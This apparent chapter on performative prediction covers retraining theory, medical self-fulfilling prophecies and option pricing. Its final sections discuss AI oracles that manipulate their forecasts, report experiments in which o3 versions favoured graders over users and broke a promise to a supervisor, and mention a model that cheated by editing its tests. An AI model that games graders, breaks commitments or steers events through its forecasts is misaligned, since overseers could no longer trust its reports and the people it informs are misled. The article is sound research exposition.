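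If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model. Two models one unit apart produce data that differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average-loss curves differ by at most εβ. Because each slope rises by at least γ per unit, the lowest points of the two curves, which are the retrained models, are at most εβ/γ apart. This ratio is below 1 when ε is less than γ/β, so each round of retraining brings the models closer together. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size.

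For the coin, γ and β are both 2 if we count only changes in the outcome, so the ratio is ε, or 0.2. This matches the four-fifths removed in each round. For the bank run, the same calculation gives the steepest slope of the reaction function, about 1.25, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Retraining in that case can end at either 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts. The theorem does not help choose among several self-consistent answers, because it applies only when the reaction is too weak to produce more than one.

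### What happens without the assumptions

If outcomes react too strongly to predictions, repeated retraining can diverge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives the example of an outcome that averages εθ when the model predicts θ. Under squared error, retraining replaces θ with εθ. If ε is 2, a first prediction of 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8 and so on, although a prediction of zero would have been stable and optimal.

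Without strong convexity, repeated retraining may never settle, even when the outcome reacts only slightly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is βyθ, the outcome y equals εθ, and θ is limited to values between −1 and 1. If the first model is above zero, y is positive, so the loss rises with θ and the best new model is −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is +1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. This happens because a slight tilt can move the lowest point of a straight line from one end to the other, whereas it would move the lowest point of a strongly convex, bowl-shaped loss only slightly. Retraining can also fail if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

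If the outcome jumps as the prediction changes, there may be no stable model, just as there may be no correct forecast, but an optimal model can still exist. For example, if the outcome is 0 when the model predicts one half or more and 1 when it predicts less, the best prediction is one half, even though it is always off by one half.

These examples show that the theorem's conclusion can fail when a condition is missing, but not that it always does. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank, using the records of 18,357 real people and an invented rule for how applicants react. The simulated applicants changed three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer, but these changes didn't affect whether they defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the reaction was weak and failed to settle when it was strong. Of the reactions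 tested, the theorem covers only the weakest (ε = 0.01).

The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the entire population after each change of model. With a finite sample, the limit on how strongly people can react to the model is halved, and the required sample size grows very fast with the number of facts recorded about each person. For the simulated bank, with ten features and one outcome, halving the tolerated error multiplies the required sample by about 2,000 (2¹¹). A real bank might need a far smaller sample, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

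### Settling on the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between a stable model and the optimum. Let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. Moving a distance d away from the stable model costs at least γd²/2 in worse fit to the present data, while steering can gain at most Lεd. The gain can cover the cost only if

d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

For the coin, with forecasts kept between 0% and 100%, this means the two models are at most 20 points apart, and the actual gap is 8.3 points.

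Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which the limit permits the worst possible result. A model θ between −1 and 1 produces data z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, which is lower when θ and z have the same sign. With β and γ set to 1 and ε to 0.75, the condition for convergence is satisfied, and the best model for any data z is θ = z.

| Model in use | Data it produces | Its loss on those data | Retrained model | Loss of the retrained model on the same data |
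|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.250 | 0.75 | −0.281 |
| 0.75 | 0.563 | −0.141 | 0.563 | −0.158 |
| 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.079 | 0.422 | −0.089 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retrained model fits the existing data better than its predecessor but performs worse once the developer deploys it. Retraining converges to θ = 0, which has the highest performative risk of any model in the range. The optimum is at the edge of the range, one unit from θ = 0, and so falls within the distance limit of 1.5.

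This loss is artificial, since it does not measure the error of a forecast. But stable models can also do badly under squared error. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the prediction does not affect the outcome's average, but larger predictions make the outcome vary more. Suppose the average is 100 and the standard deviation is half the prediction. The stable model predicts 100 and has a mean squared error of 2,500. The optimal model predicts 80, which is 20 too low, but its mean squared error is 2,000.

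They also describe a case like Bob's leap, in which every model is stable. The model's prediction for a person becomes the average outcome for people like them, and higher predictions produce a wider spread of outcomes. The optimal model predicts zero for everyone, and everyone gets zero. If the outcome were income, the model with the lowest error would leave everyone with no income.

### Aiming at the optimum directly

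Finding the optimum is easier if performative risk has a single valley, because a developer can then keep moving downhill. Miller and colleagues show that two conditions together guarantee this shape. The first is that ε is at most γ/2β, half the limit for retraining. The second is that the data produced by a blend of two models gives an average loss no higher than a blend of the data each model produces. In the table's example, ε is 0.75, between the two limits of 0.5 and 1. Retraining therefore converges, but performative risk has a hill instead of a valley.

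One way to reduce the risk is to deploy slightly altered models and see which do better. This requires almost no knowledge of how the data respond to the model, but it takes a great deal of data. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs less. The developer first deploys randomly chosen models to estimate how the data shift with the parameters, then uses that estimate to compute the best model. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of the lowest risk with ten parameters takes about a million observations with the first method and a thousand with the second.

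On the simulated bank with a very weak reaction, the two-stage method needed a few thousand observations, while trial and error had not fully converged after a million. Both were eventually more accurate than methods that retrain continually. Some of that advantage may be due to the retraining methods learning slowly, since a reaction that weak leaves little to gain by steering. When Miller and colleagues made the reaction a million times stronger, beyond the range of their theory, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy and trial and error failed.

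The test suited the two-stage method well because the simulated applicants reacted linearly, exactly as the method assumes. A real bank would also have to apply randomly chosen lending rules to real applicants during the first stage. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an approach that requires trying fewer models. The developer can use data gathered under one model to calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data, so the only uncertainty is how the data would shift if the other model were used. If the developer can put a limit on that shift, they can rule out some poor models without using them.

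### A trial that misleads

Companies often try a model on a few users before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how far such a trial can be trusted when both the trial users and the wider population may react to the predictions. They show that in the worst case, the trial users' reactions make the predictions come true, while the wider population's reactions make them false.

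Suppose a German job centre tries out a model in Bavaria, and the model predicts that 70% of a certain group will still be unemployed in a year. Bavarian caseworkers give up on these people, and 70% of them remain unemployed, so the model appears to be perfect. When the employment agency introduces it nationally, caseworkers elsewhere respond to the same prediction by offering training. Only 40% of the group there remain unemployed, so the prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points.

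Rodemann and colleagues derive upper limits on how much worse a model can do outside its sample. The limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Repeated retraining on the altered sample raises the limits further, and the limits grow exponentially with the number of rounds if the reaction is strong enough. They advise keeping the model fitted before anyone had reacted and using the later data only to estimate how many people react.

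They illustrate the limits with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. They calculate, with 95% confidence, that the model's log loss is at most 0.3 higher in the population than in the sample. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that limit, and the changed records account for the rest. The limit is loose, since answering "50%" to every question would give a loss of only 0.69.

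The records do not include any predictions that job centres made at the time, so those 1,816 changes cannot be linked to a model, and Rodemann and colleagues therefore call the exercise an illustration. In a second exercise, they simulated policies that gave training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 people, and assumed that the training always worked. The limit on the error rose with the share of people trained, but the error itself need not rise. If everybody received training that never failed, a forecaster who knew this could predict every outcome correctly. The trade-off applies to developers who do not know how people will react.

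### Real reactions

The theory has advanced much faster than the measurement of people's reactions to predictions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey from February 2026, found no distribution map collected from real deployments. Each deployment reveals the reaction to just one model, so mapping the reactions to many would be slow and expensive, and in some settings unethical. Most experiments instead combine a fixed set of real records with an invented rule for how people respond, as in the bank simulation. The survey cites only two studies that come close to tests on real data, one from Wisconsin's public schools. Neither study is mainly about performative prediction, and neither dataset has been released.

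Ordinary records are poor evidence of how predictions affect outcomes. If a school has used only one model, every student with the same record has received the same prediction, so the developer cannot tell from the data what a different prediction would have done. The developer therefore cannot separate the model's influence on students from the accuracy it would have had without that influence. Researchers had the same problem with teachers' expectations.

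Real reactions are probably not fixed and smooth. Cut-offs like the one in the Wisconsin schools produce jumps, which the retraining theorem does not cover, although Perdomo's later forecasting method can handle them. Most applicants also see only a model's answers, not its parameters, so a change in the parameters should affect the data only if it changes the answers. Some researchers have reworked the theory to define sensitivity by a model's answers instead of its parameters. This also makes the convexity condition easier to meet for neural networks, whose loss is usually far from convex in their parameters.

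People also take time to react to a new model. Drivers may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may need years to discover what a new model rewards. The original framework assumes that a given model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. Later versions let the data depend on earlier data too. If 30% of the people who have not yet reacted to a new model do so each month, about 12% still have not reacted after six months. A bank that retrains every month therefore fits its model to a mixture of old and new behavior. Retraining can still converge if the data depend weakly enough on both the model and earlier data.

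Other causes change the data at the same time. Fybish and Susnjak mention that a hospital's patients age, which would change its data even if the hospital had no model. Several banks may also judge the same applicants, so each bank's data depend on the others' models. When all the banks retrain their models, the process can either converge or become chaotic.

The theory is still useful. When reactions are gradual and weak, as they were in the experiments on optimism before a test, a stable model will probably be close to the optimum and ordinary retraining will find it. But nobody has measured the sensitivity of a real lending or hospital model well enough to say whether it falls below γ/β.

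A developer who could find the optimum might still be wrong to use it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* advises against modeling voters' reactions to make an election forecast more accurate, because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. The survey also describes a method by Michael Kim and Perdomo for cases where a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about. The developer learns how each possible prediction would change that person's chances, then picks the prediction with the lowest expected loss.

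Suppose a student has a 60% chance of graduating without help and a 90% chance with it, and she gets help only if she is predicted to drop out. Predicting that she will graduate is wrong 40% of the time, and predicting that she will drop out is wrong 90% of the time. A developer who counts only errors will therefore predict that she graduates, and she will get no help. With Kim and Perdomo's method, the developer can switch to a different loss after learning how predictions affect outcomes. If the new loss counts each student who drops out, the developer would minimize it by predicting that she will drop out, and she would get help.

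## Forecasts that are accurate because of the harm they do

The Wisconsin schools give extra help to students who are predicted to do poorly, but hospitals sometimes do the reverse. When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients who are predicted to do well. Patients who are predicted to do badly then go without it. If the treatment would have helped them, more of them die, which makes the forecasts look more accurate. A record of accurate forecasts therefore doesn't show that they were harmless, or that they would have been right if nobody had acted on them.

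### Refusing treatment to the wrong patients

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is refusing treatment to the patients who would benefit and giving it to those who gain nothing from it.

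To use invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| Tumour | Forecast of survival | Survivors if doctors treat everyone | Survivors if doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Medical researchers usually judge such a model by its *discrimination*, or how well it separates patients who survive from patients who die. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

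The AUC rises from 0.60 when doctors treat everyone to 0.71 when they follow the model, so the model appears to have improved although 20 more people have died. The AUC rises because three-quarters of the survivors now have slow-growing tumours and two-thirds of the dead had fast-growing ones. A survivor therefore has a better forecast than a patient who died 50% of the time, and the same forecast 42% of the time. The model's average squared error also falls, from 0.24 to 0.22, even though its forecast of 40% is now 20 points too high.

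Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for models that divide patients into two groups. They assume that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that it now treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if the groups' survival rates move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Whether a rise is good news depends on what the hospital did before:

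| Earlier practice | Who gets treatment now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients with bad forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients with bad forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

The model's accuracy on old records does not affect this table. A hospital that judges the model only by its AUC can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it had treated no one before, then used the model to find patients with fast-growing tumours and treated them. Their survival would rise from 20% to 40%, saving 20 lives, but the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60, and the hospital might withdraw the model.

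Calibration is a better warning sign. In the first example, doctors comparing forecasts with results would see that only 20% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated before and after doctors start using it has had no effect on outcomes. But retraining removes the warning. A model retrained on the new records gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance, doctors still refuse them radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, and an auditor with only the latest records would find nothing wrong.

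The researchers used simulated data. In some simulations the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm, even though the treatment effects weren't unusually large. Doctors do use forecasts in this way, for instance in small-cell lung cancer, where they use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to die soon. That may be sensible if treatment is futile for those patients, but doctors can't tell whether it would have been futile from the deaths of patients who didn't receive it.

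### What doctors stop learning

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how a forecast can persist after the facts that justified it have changed. Its example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure in that group. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it doesn't give them ECMO.

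*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that the obstacle to learning remains even when the forecast does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast was right and did no harm, but the patient's record looks the same as that of someone whom treatment would have saved.

### A formula that traders helped to make true

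A model can also become accurate because people use it, without obviously hurting anyone. The best-known case involves *call options*, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a set price. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by buying half a share for $50, using $5 of their own money and $45 of borrowed money. The half share will be worth $55 or $45, which leaves $10 or nothing after the trader repays the loan. The option should therefore also cost $5. At any other price, someone could make a riskless profit, called *arbitrage*, by buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one.

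In 1973, Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", published a version of this argument for prices that move continuously. The resulting Black–Scholes formula assumes that traders can borrow freely and trade at no cost, and it implies that huge one-day falls are practically impossible. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year.

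At first the formula matched market prices only roughly, but the fit improved. Traders used the formula to look for mispriced options, and their buying and selling moved prices towards it. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, therefore argue that the formula did not describe a pattern that already existed. The market also came to resemble the formula's assumptions. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, gives the example of an American rule that limited borrowing to buy shares. Options dealers gained an exemption as long as they held roughly the theory's recommended number of shares. They could then finance those holdings entirely with borrowed money, as the theory assumed.

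The formula fit option prices less well after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by about a fifth in one day. Under the formula's assumptions, that day's fall in share-index futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since then, options that protect against a large fall in the market have tended to cost more than the formula implies.

MacKenzie takes this breakdown as evidence that traders had not simply been learning the correct price. The evidence is not conclusive, since traders could have learned that the formula worked in calm markets and later learned that markets are not always calm. Mixon (2009) found that some aspects of option pricing did not change correspondingly when options trading boomed, and concluded that the model refined methods traders were already using. The model probably had some influence on prices, but the evidence is not enough to determine how much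 of the improved fit that influence explains.

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes several grades of influence:

- *Generic performativity* means only that people such as traders or regulators use a theory.
- *Effective performativity* means that their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- *Barnesian performativity*, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using the theory makes the economy more like the theory's description of it.
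- *Counterperformativity* means that using the theory makes the economy less like that description.

MacKenzie's terms "Barnesian performativity" and "counterperformativity" correspond roughly to self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. He prefers the new terms partly because a model built into software or office routines can have these effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. He also argues that not every formula could have made itself true. If traders had adopted a formula that gave double the Black–Scholes price, buyers would have kept losing money until they abandoned it.

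MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses the 1987 crash as its main example of a model that becomes less accurate when people use it. Investors who follow the model to protect themselves against losses have to sell shares as prices fall. If many do so at once, they push prices down further and help cause the kind of crash that the model treats as practically impossible.

### How far a predictor can move people

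The more a company can move people, the less its accurate predictions reveal about its foresight. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this ability. An investigator lists the actions a company could take, such as different ways for a video site to rank its clips, and estimates how much each would change users' behaviour. The company's *performative power* is the largest average change:

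P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what that user would do under action f, dist measures the difference between the two, and E is the expected value. The result depends on which users, actions and behaviour the investigator chooses to study.

A company with little performative power has little to gain from steering its users. If one unit of change in the data alters the loss by at most L, and the company's performative power is P, a model trained in the ordinary way has a performative risk at most 4LP above that of the performative optimum. Competition can reduce this power. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two companies offering equally good services have no performative power. In another, many competing companies end up close to a performatively stable model, but if they collude, they choose the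 performative optimum and steer users together.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much search engines can influence what people click. The researchers recruited 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of their everyday searches, almost all of them on Google. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers analysed 45,625 of these, leaving out each person's first four days in case people behaved differently just after joining the study.

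Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, but 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Shopping boxes and advertisements reduced its clicks further. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, adding these features and moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 66%.

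In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Any of these orders would therefore have looked accurate if judged by clicks. But the result Google ranked first got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put them there, so Google's ranking partly predicted what users would choose as well as influencing it.

The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, not a random sample of the public. The analysis also assumes that a rearranged page did not affect how people behaved in later searches. The experiment measured clicks, so it cannot show whether people found what they wanted.

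### Telling influence from foresight

The most direct check is to withhold forecasts at random. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving only some doctors access to a model, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. In the radiotherapy example, 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive under doctors with the model, and 40% under doctors without it. If the hospital also recorded the hidden forecasts, the AUC would be 0.71 where doctors saw the forecasts and 0.60 where they did not. The 0.60 measures how well the model predicts outcomes it doesn't affect, and the additional 0.11 comes from the forecasts' influence on doctors.

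Such trials can be expensive because they may need many patients. Under the usual statistical standards, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 40% to 20% requires about 80 of these patients in each group. Detecting a fall from 40% to 38% requires about 9,300 in each group. Assigning all of a doctor's patients to the same group usually raises both numbers, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing results before and after a model's introduction is cheaper, but other treatments may have changed at the same time. Public forecasts are also difficult to withhold from a comparison group. A newspaper can't, for example, hide its warning of a bank run from half the depositors in a town.

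Researchers can instead vary the forecast and compare the outcomes, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did when they named pupils at random. This can reveal the slope of the reaction function, whereas withholding a forecast shows only the total effect of using it. But it may require giving people false or inferior information, which is unacceptable for a patient deciding whether to have treatment, though tolerable in small amounts for search results. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's case against Google, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results.

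Cut-offs sometimes allow researchers to estimate a forecast's effect without an experiment. Hardt and colleagues suggest comparing items that a platform scores almost equally but displays in different positions. Similarly, a hospital could compare patients just above and just below its 10% threshold for ECMO. If the two groups are otherwise alike but many more patients survive above the threshold, access to treatment probably explains the difference. The comparison is weak evidence about patients far from the threshold, and it fails if doctors adjust borderline forecasts to get treatment for patients they think will do well.

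*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a bad forecast. Giving those outcomes less weight leaves less data to learn from. Patients treated despite a bad forecast may also be unusual, for example because their doctors saw a reason for hope that the model missed.

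An institution can also judge a model by the decisions it leads to. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that an institution should compare a model's effects with those of its current practice, not with a perfect alternative. The cancer hospital would compare survival and side effects under the model with those from when it treated everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would also have the model estimate each patient's survival both with and without radiotherapy, instead of making a single forecast. The estimates would be 60% either way for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing ones, so doctors could see whom the treatment helps. Such estimates require large, detailed randomised trials, or records that include every important reason why some patients received treatment and others did not.

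Judging a forecast by the decisions it leads to does not show whether it was true. An exaggerated warning might do more good than an honest one by frightening smokers into quitting. Someone also has to decide which effects count. If radiotherapy saves 20 people but makes 80 others sicker in their last months, the hospital needs more than survival figures to decide what to do. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that such choices should be made by the people affected, not by the model's developers.

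## Why an oracle might choose a manipulative forecast

The cancer hospital's model looked more accurate because doctors' use of it harmed patients, but it would have given the same forecasts if no doctor had read them. A more capable system might predict how people would respond to each possible answer and use those predictions to choose which answer to give.

AI safety researchers discuss this possibility in connection with *oracles*, AI systems built only to answer questions or make predictions. Rubi and Johannes warn in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle's answers can still manipulate the world, even though it seems safer than a system that can trade shares or send emails. One of their examples is a highly trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and the price rises, while a forecast of a fall makes them sell and the price drops. Either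 forecast would be right, so the facts about the companies don't settle which one the oracle gives.

### Six claims behind the worry

The argument that such an oracle might manipulate people relies on six claims:

1. People read the oracle's answers and act on them.
2. Different answers would lead to different outcomes, and several answers might each come true.
3. The oracle can predict how people would respond to each answer.
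4. Training has made it favour the answer that will score best once people have responded.
5. Answers score best when they make the outcome predictable.
6. Some predictable outcomes are bad for people.

People will almost certainly act on an oracle's answers, since that is usually why they ask. Heitzig argues that the problem is therefore the oracle's agency, not its influence in itself, because several answers may be self-consistent and the oracle's choice among them affects what happens.

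The share-price example overstates how easily several answers can come true. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trusted oracle forecasts that it will cost $120 in a month. Buyers may bid the price up to $120, although traders who think the company is worth only $100 will then sell. But if the oracle forecasts that the price will rise by 20% after tomorrow, the forecast tends to defeat itself, because people who believe it buy today. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) discusses such self-defeating predictions. Its oldest example is the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and so led its people to repent, which saved the city.

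An oracle that optimizes only for its score can have an incentive to manipulate even when just one forecast is self-consistent, because it can usually improve its score by exaggerating.

### How far a forecast can move the outcome

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Predicting perverse donors* that a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily far from what would have happened without it. A donor has written your cause a cheque for £1 million and would give at most £2 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than you predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero, whatever the original cheque was for. If the new cheque is instead for £1 more than you predicted, the only accurate prediction is £2 million, again whatever the original amount.

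This donor follows the prediction pound for pound, so the reaction function has a slope of 1. With a gentler slope, the damage is much smaller. Suppose the donor starts from £1 million, moves s pounds for every pound by which your prediction differs from that, and then subtracts £1,000 out of spite. The self-consistent prediction is

£1,000,000 − £1,000/(1 − s).

| Slope s | Self-consistent prediction |
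|---|---|
| 0.15 | £998,824 |
| 0.9 | £990,000 |
| 0.99 | £900,000 |
| 0.999 | £0 |

A small push therefore changes the outcome a lot only if people follow the forecast almost completely. Armstrong accepts that donors are rarely that responsive, and that most real self-fulfilling forecasts concern events that could easily have gone either way.

Armstrong is more worried about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose you own a company that makes $100,000 a year, and a very capable AI forecasts a profit of zero for next year. You conclude that it has foreseen some disaster, so you close the company, and the profit is zero. If it had forecast $10 million, you might have searched your projects for one that could earn that much, found a wild gamble, and put all your money into it. In his strangest example, the AI forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. If you split the digits into 19,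 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and replace each number with the corresponding letter, you get "SUPERINT". You take this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns you exactly that sum. This last case is far-fetched, but the zero forecast requires only an owner who trusts the AI and doesn't ask for its reasons.

### Which outcomes pay, and who suffers

Under the usual scoring rules, forecasters do better when the outcome is nearly certain. But an oracle rewarded for beating other forecasters may gain more from causing a surprise. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), several people argue about how a prediction machine will behave. One of them, an economist, raises a similar point by comparing the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit when an event turns out to be more likely than its price implied.

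Suppose the market gives a factory a 2% chance of burning down this year. A ticket that pays $1 if it burns costs 2 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 98 cents. A trader who guards the factory against fire can make at most 2 cents per ticket, while a trader who burns it down makes 98 cents. An AI system trained on trading profits could therefore have a different incentive from one trained on a quadratic score.

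Predictable outcomes need not be bad. Rubi and Johannes warn that the most predictable worlds may be those in which humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. That warning applies to an oracle trying to make everything predictable, but an oracle scored on one question about one bank gains only by making that bank's fate more certain.

Self-confirming answers will probably often look good to the people who receive them. If an oracle forecasts that you will carry out a plan and that it will ruin you, you will probably drop the plan, and the forecast will be wrong. A forecast of disaster can still come true if people don't see how their actions cause it, or if each person is better off acting in a way that helps to cause it. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw is wise to withdraw too.

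### Training on questions with known answers

The weakest claim is that training for accuracy produces a system that tries to make its forecasts accurate by influencing events. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether certain banks suffered runs in 2025, using outcomes that are already recorded. Changing a forecast from 10% to 90% changes the model's score but not what happened to the bank, so training never rewards influence. The same is true when a language model learns to predict the next word of an existing document.

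*Inner alignment* is the problem of making a model pursue the objective its developers trained it on and not some other aim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that predictive models present the easiest known version of this problem because prediction is such a simple objective.

Several recent forecasting systems learned from questions of this kind. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model made forecasts as of several dates before each event was decided, and could search only for news articles published by each date. The researchers scored each forecast against the known outcome. On new questions, the model's average squared error, summed over the possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with more than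 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real historical questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, and tested the trained model with simulated bets, which could not move the market. Developers can also make questions from old news, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025).

These models were trained on events that were already over, so none of them could have learned that steering an event would be rewarded. For the same reason, their training provides no evidence about whether they would steer events if they could. Finding out would require a test in which people acted on the forecasts.

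### One training record, several aims

A model that never gained from influencing outcomes during training might still influence them later. Rubi and Johannes point out that very different policies can fit a set of resolved questions equally well. The table compares four such policies. For the bank, it uses the quadratic score and assumes a 10% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast.

| What the model does | Resolved question, where the evidence supports 70% | The bank run, once the forecast is published |
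|---|---|---|
| Forecasts what would happen if nobody saw the answer | 70% | 10% |
| Gives an answer that will be right once it is out | 70% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Gives the answer with the best expected score | 70% | 100% |
| Seeks the best total score over all future questions | 70% | Whatever leads to the easiest questions later |

A developer who looked only at the training scores could not tell these models apart. A model that tries to make its past forecasts come true whenever it can would also get a perfect record in training, where it never has the chance to do so.

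A capable model would probably know that it can influence events. Text about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies is easy to find, so a model trained on a large part of the web could work out that its own forecasts might have such effects. But a model can know about an effect without choosing its answer because of it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a system could accurately forecast the consequences of its own answers without having any stake in them.

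Rubi and Johannes give one reason to expect the honest policy. Both an honest forecaster and a score-maximiser have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate which report will score highest. The extra step doesn't improve the score on resolved questions, so training may favour the simpler policy. This is plausible, but it is a guess about which policies training tends to produce. An honest policy would also give the bank's forecaster no basis for choosing among its three accurate answers.

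Recent experiments show that some models learn to take the scorer into account. The experiments concern automatic graders that score a model's work during training. They did not test forecasting, so none of the models could influence an event by predicting it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a *reinforcement learning* run that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward.

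The researchers further trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents might state that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, while another copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the code follows the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is favouring the grader over the users. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favoured the grader more than earlier ones did.

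In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. This weakens the argument from simplicity, because taking the grader into account is an extra step that training apparently encouraged. But a coding grader can be fooled, so attention to the grader can raise a model's score during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked its code. On one coding habit, the grader's supposed preferences shifted its behaviour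 by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A forecaster graded with a proper scoring rule on resolved questions has no comparable way to cheat, and it gains nothing extra by attending to the score. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

Many people get forecasts from general-purpose chatbots, which are not trained solely to predict accurately. Bengio and colleagues note that training on human ratings rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. This gives the chatbot an incentive to please raters, which is a kind of influence, though different from an incentive to change the event being forecast.

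### When the outcome comes after the forecast

Depending on the method, training can reward a model for influencing events if the developer uses outcomes that the model's published forecasts have affected. For example, a newspaper might publish a model's forecasts of bank runs in many similar towns, and the developer might then use the outcomes to improve the model.

One method adjusts each forecast towards what happened, which leads to the same stable forecasts as repeated retraining. It treats each outcome as given, so it never rewards a forecast for making a run more likely.

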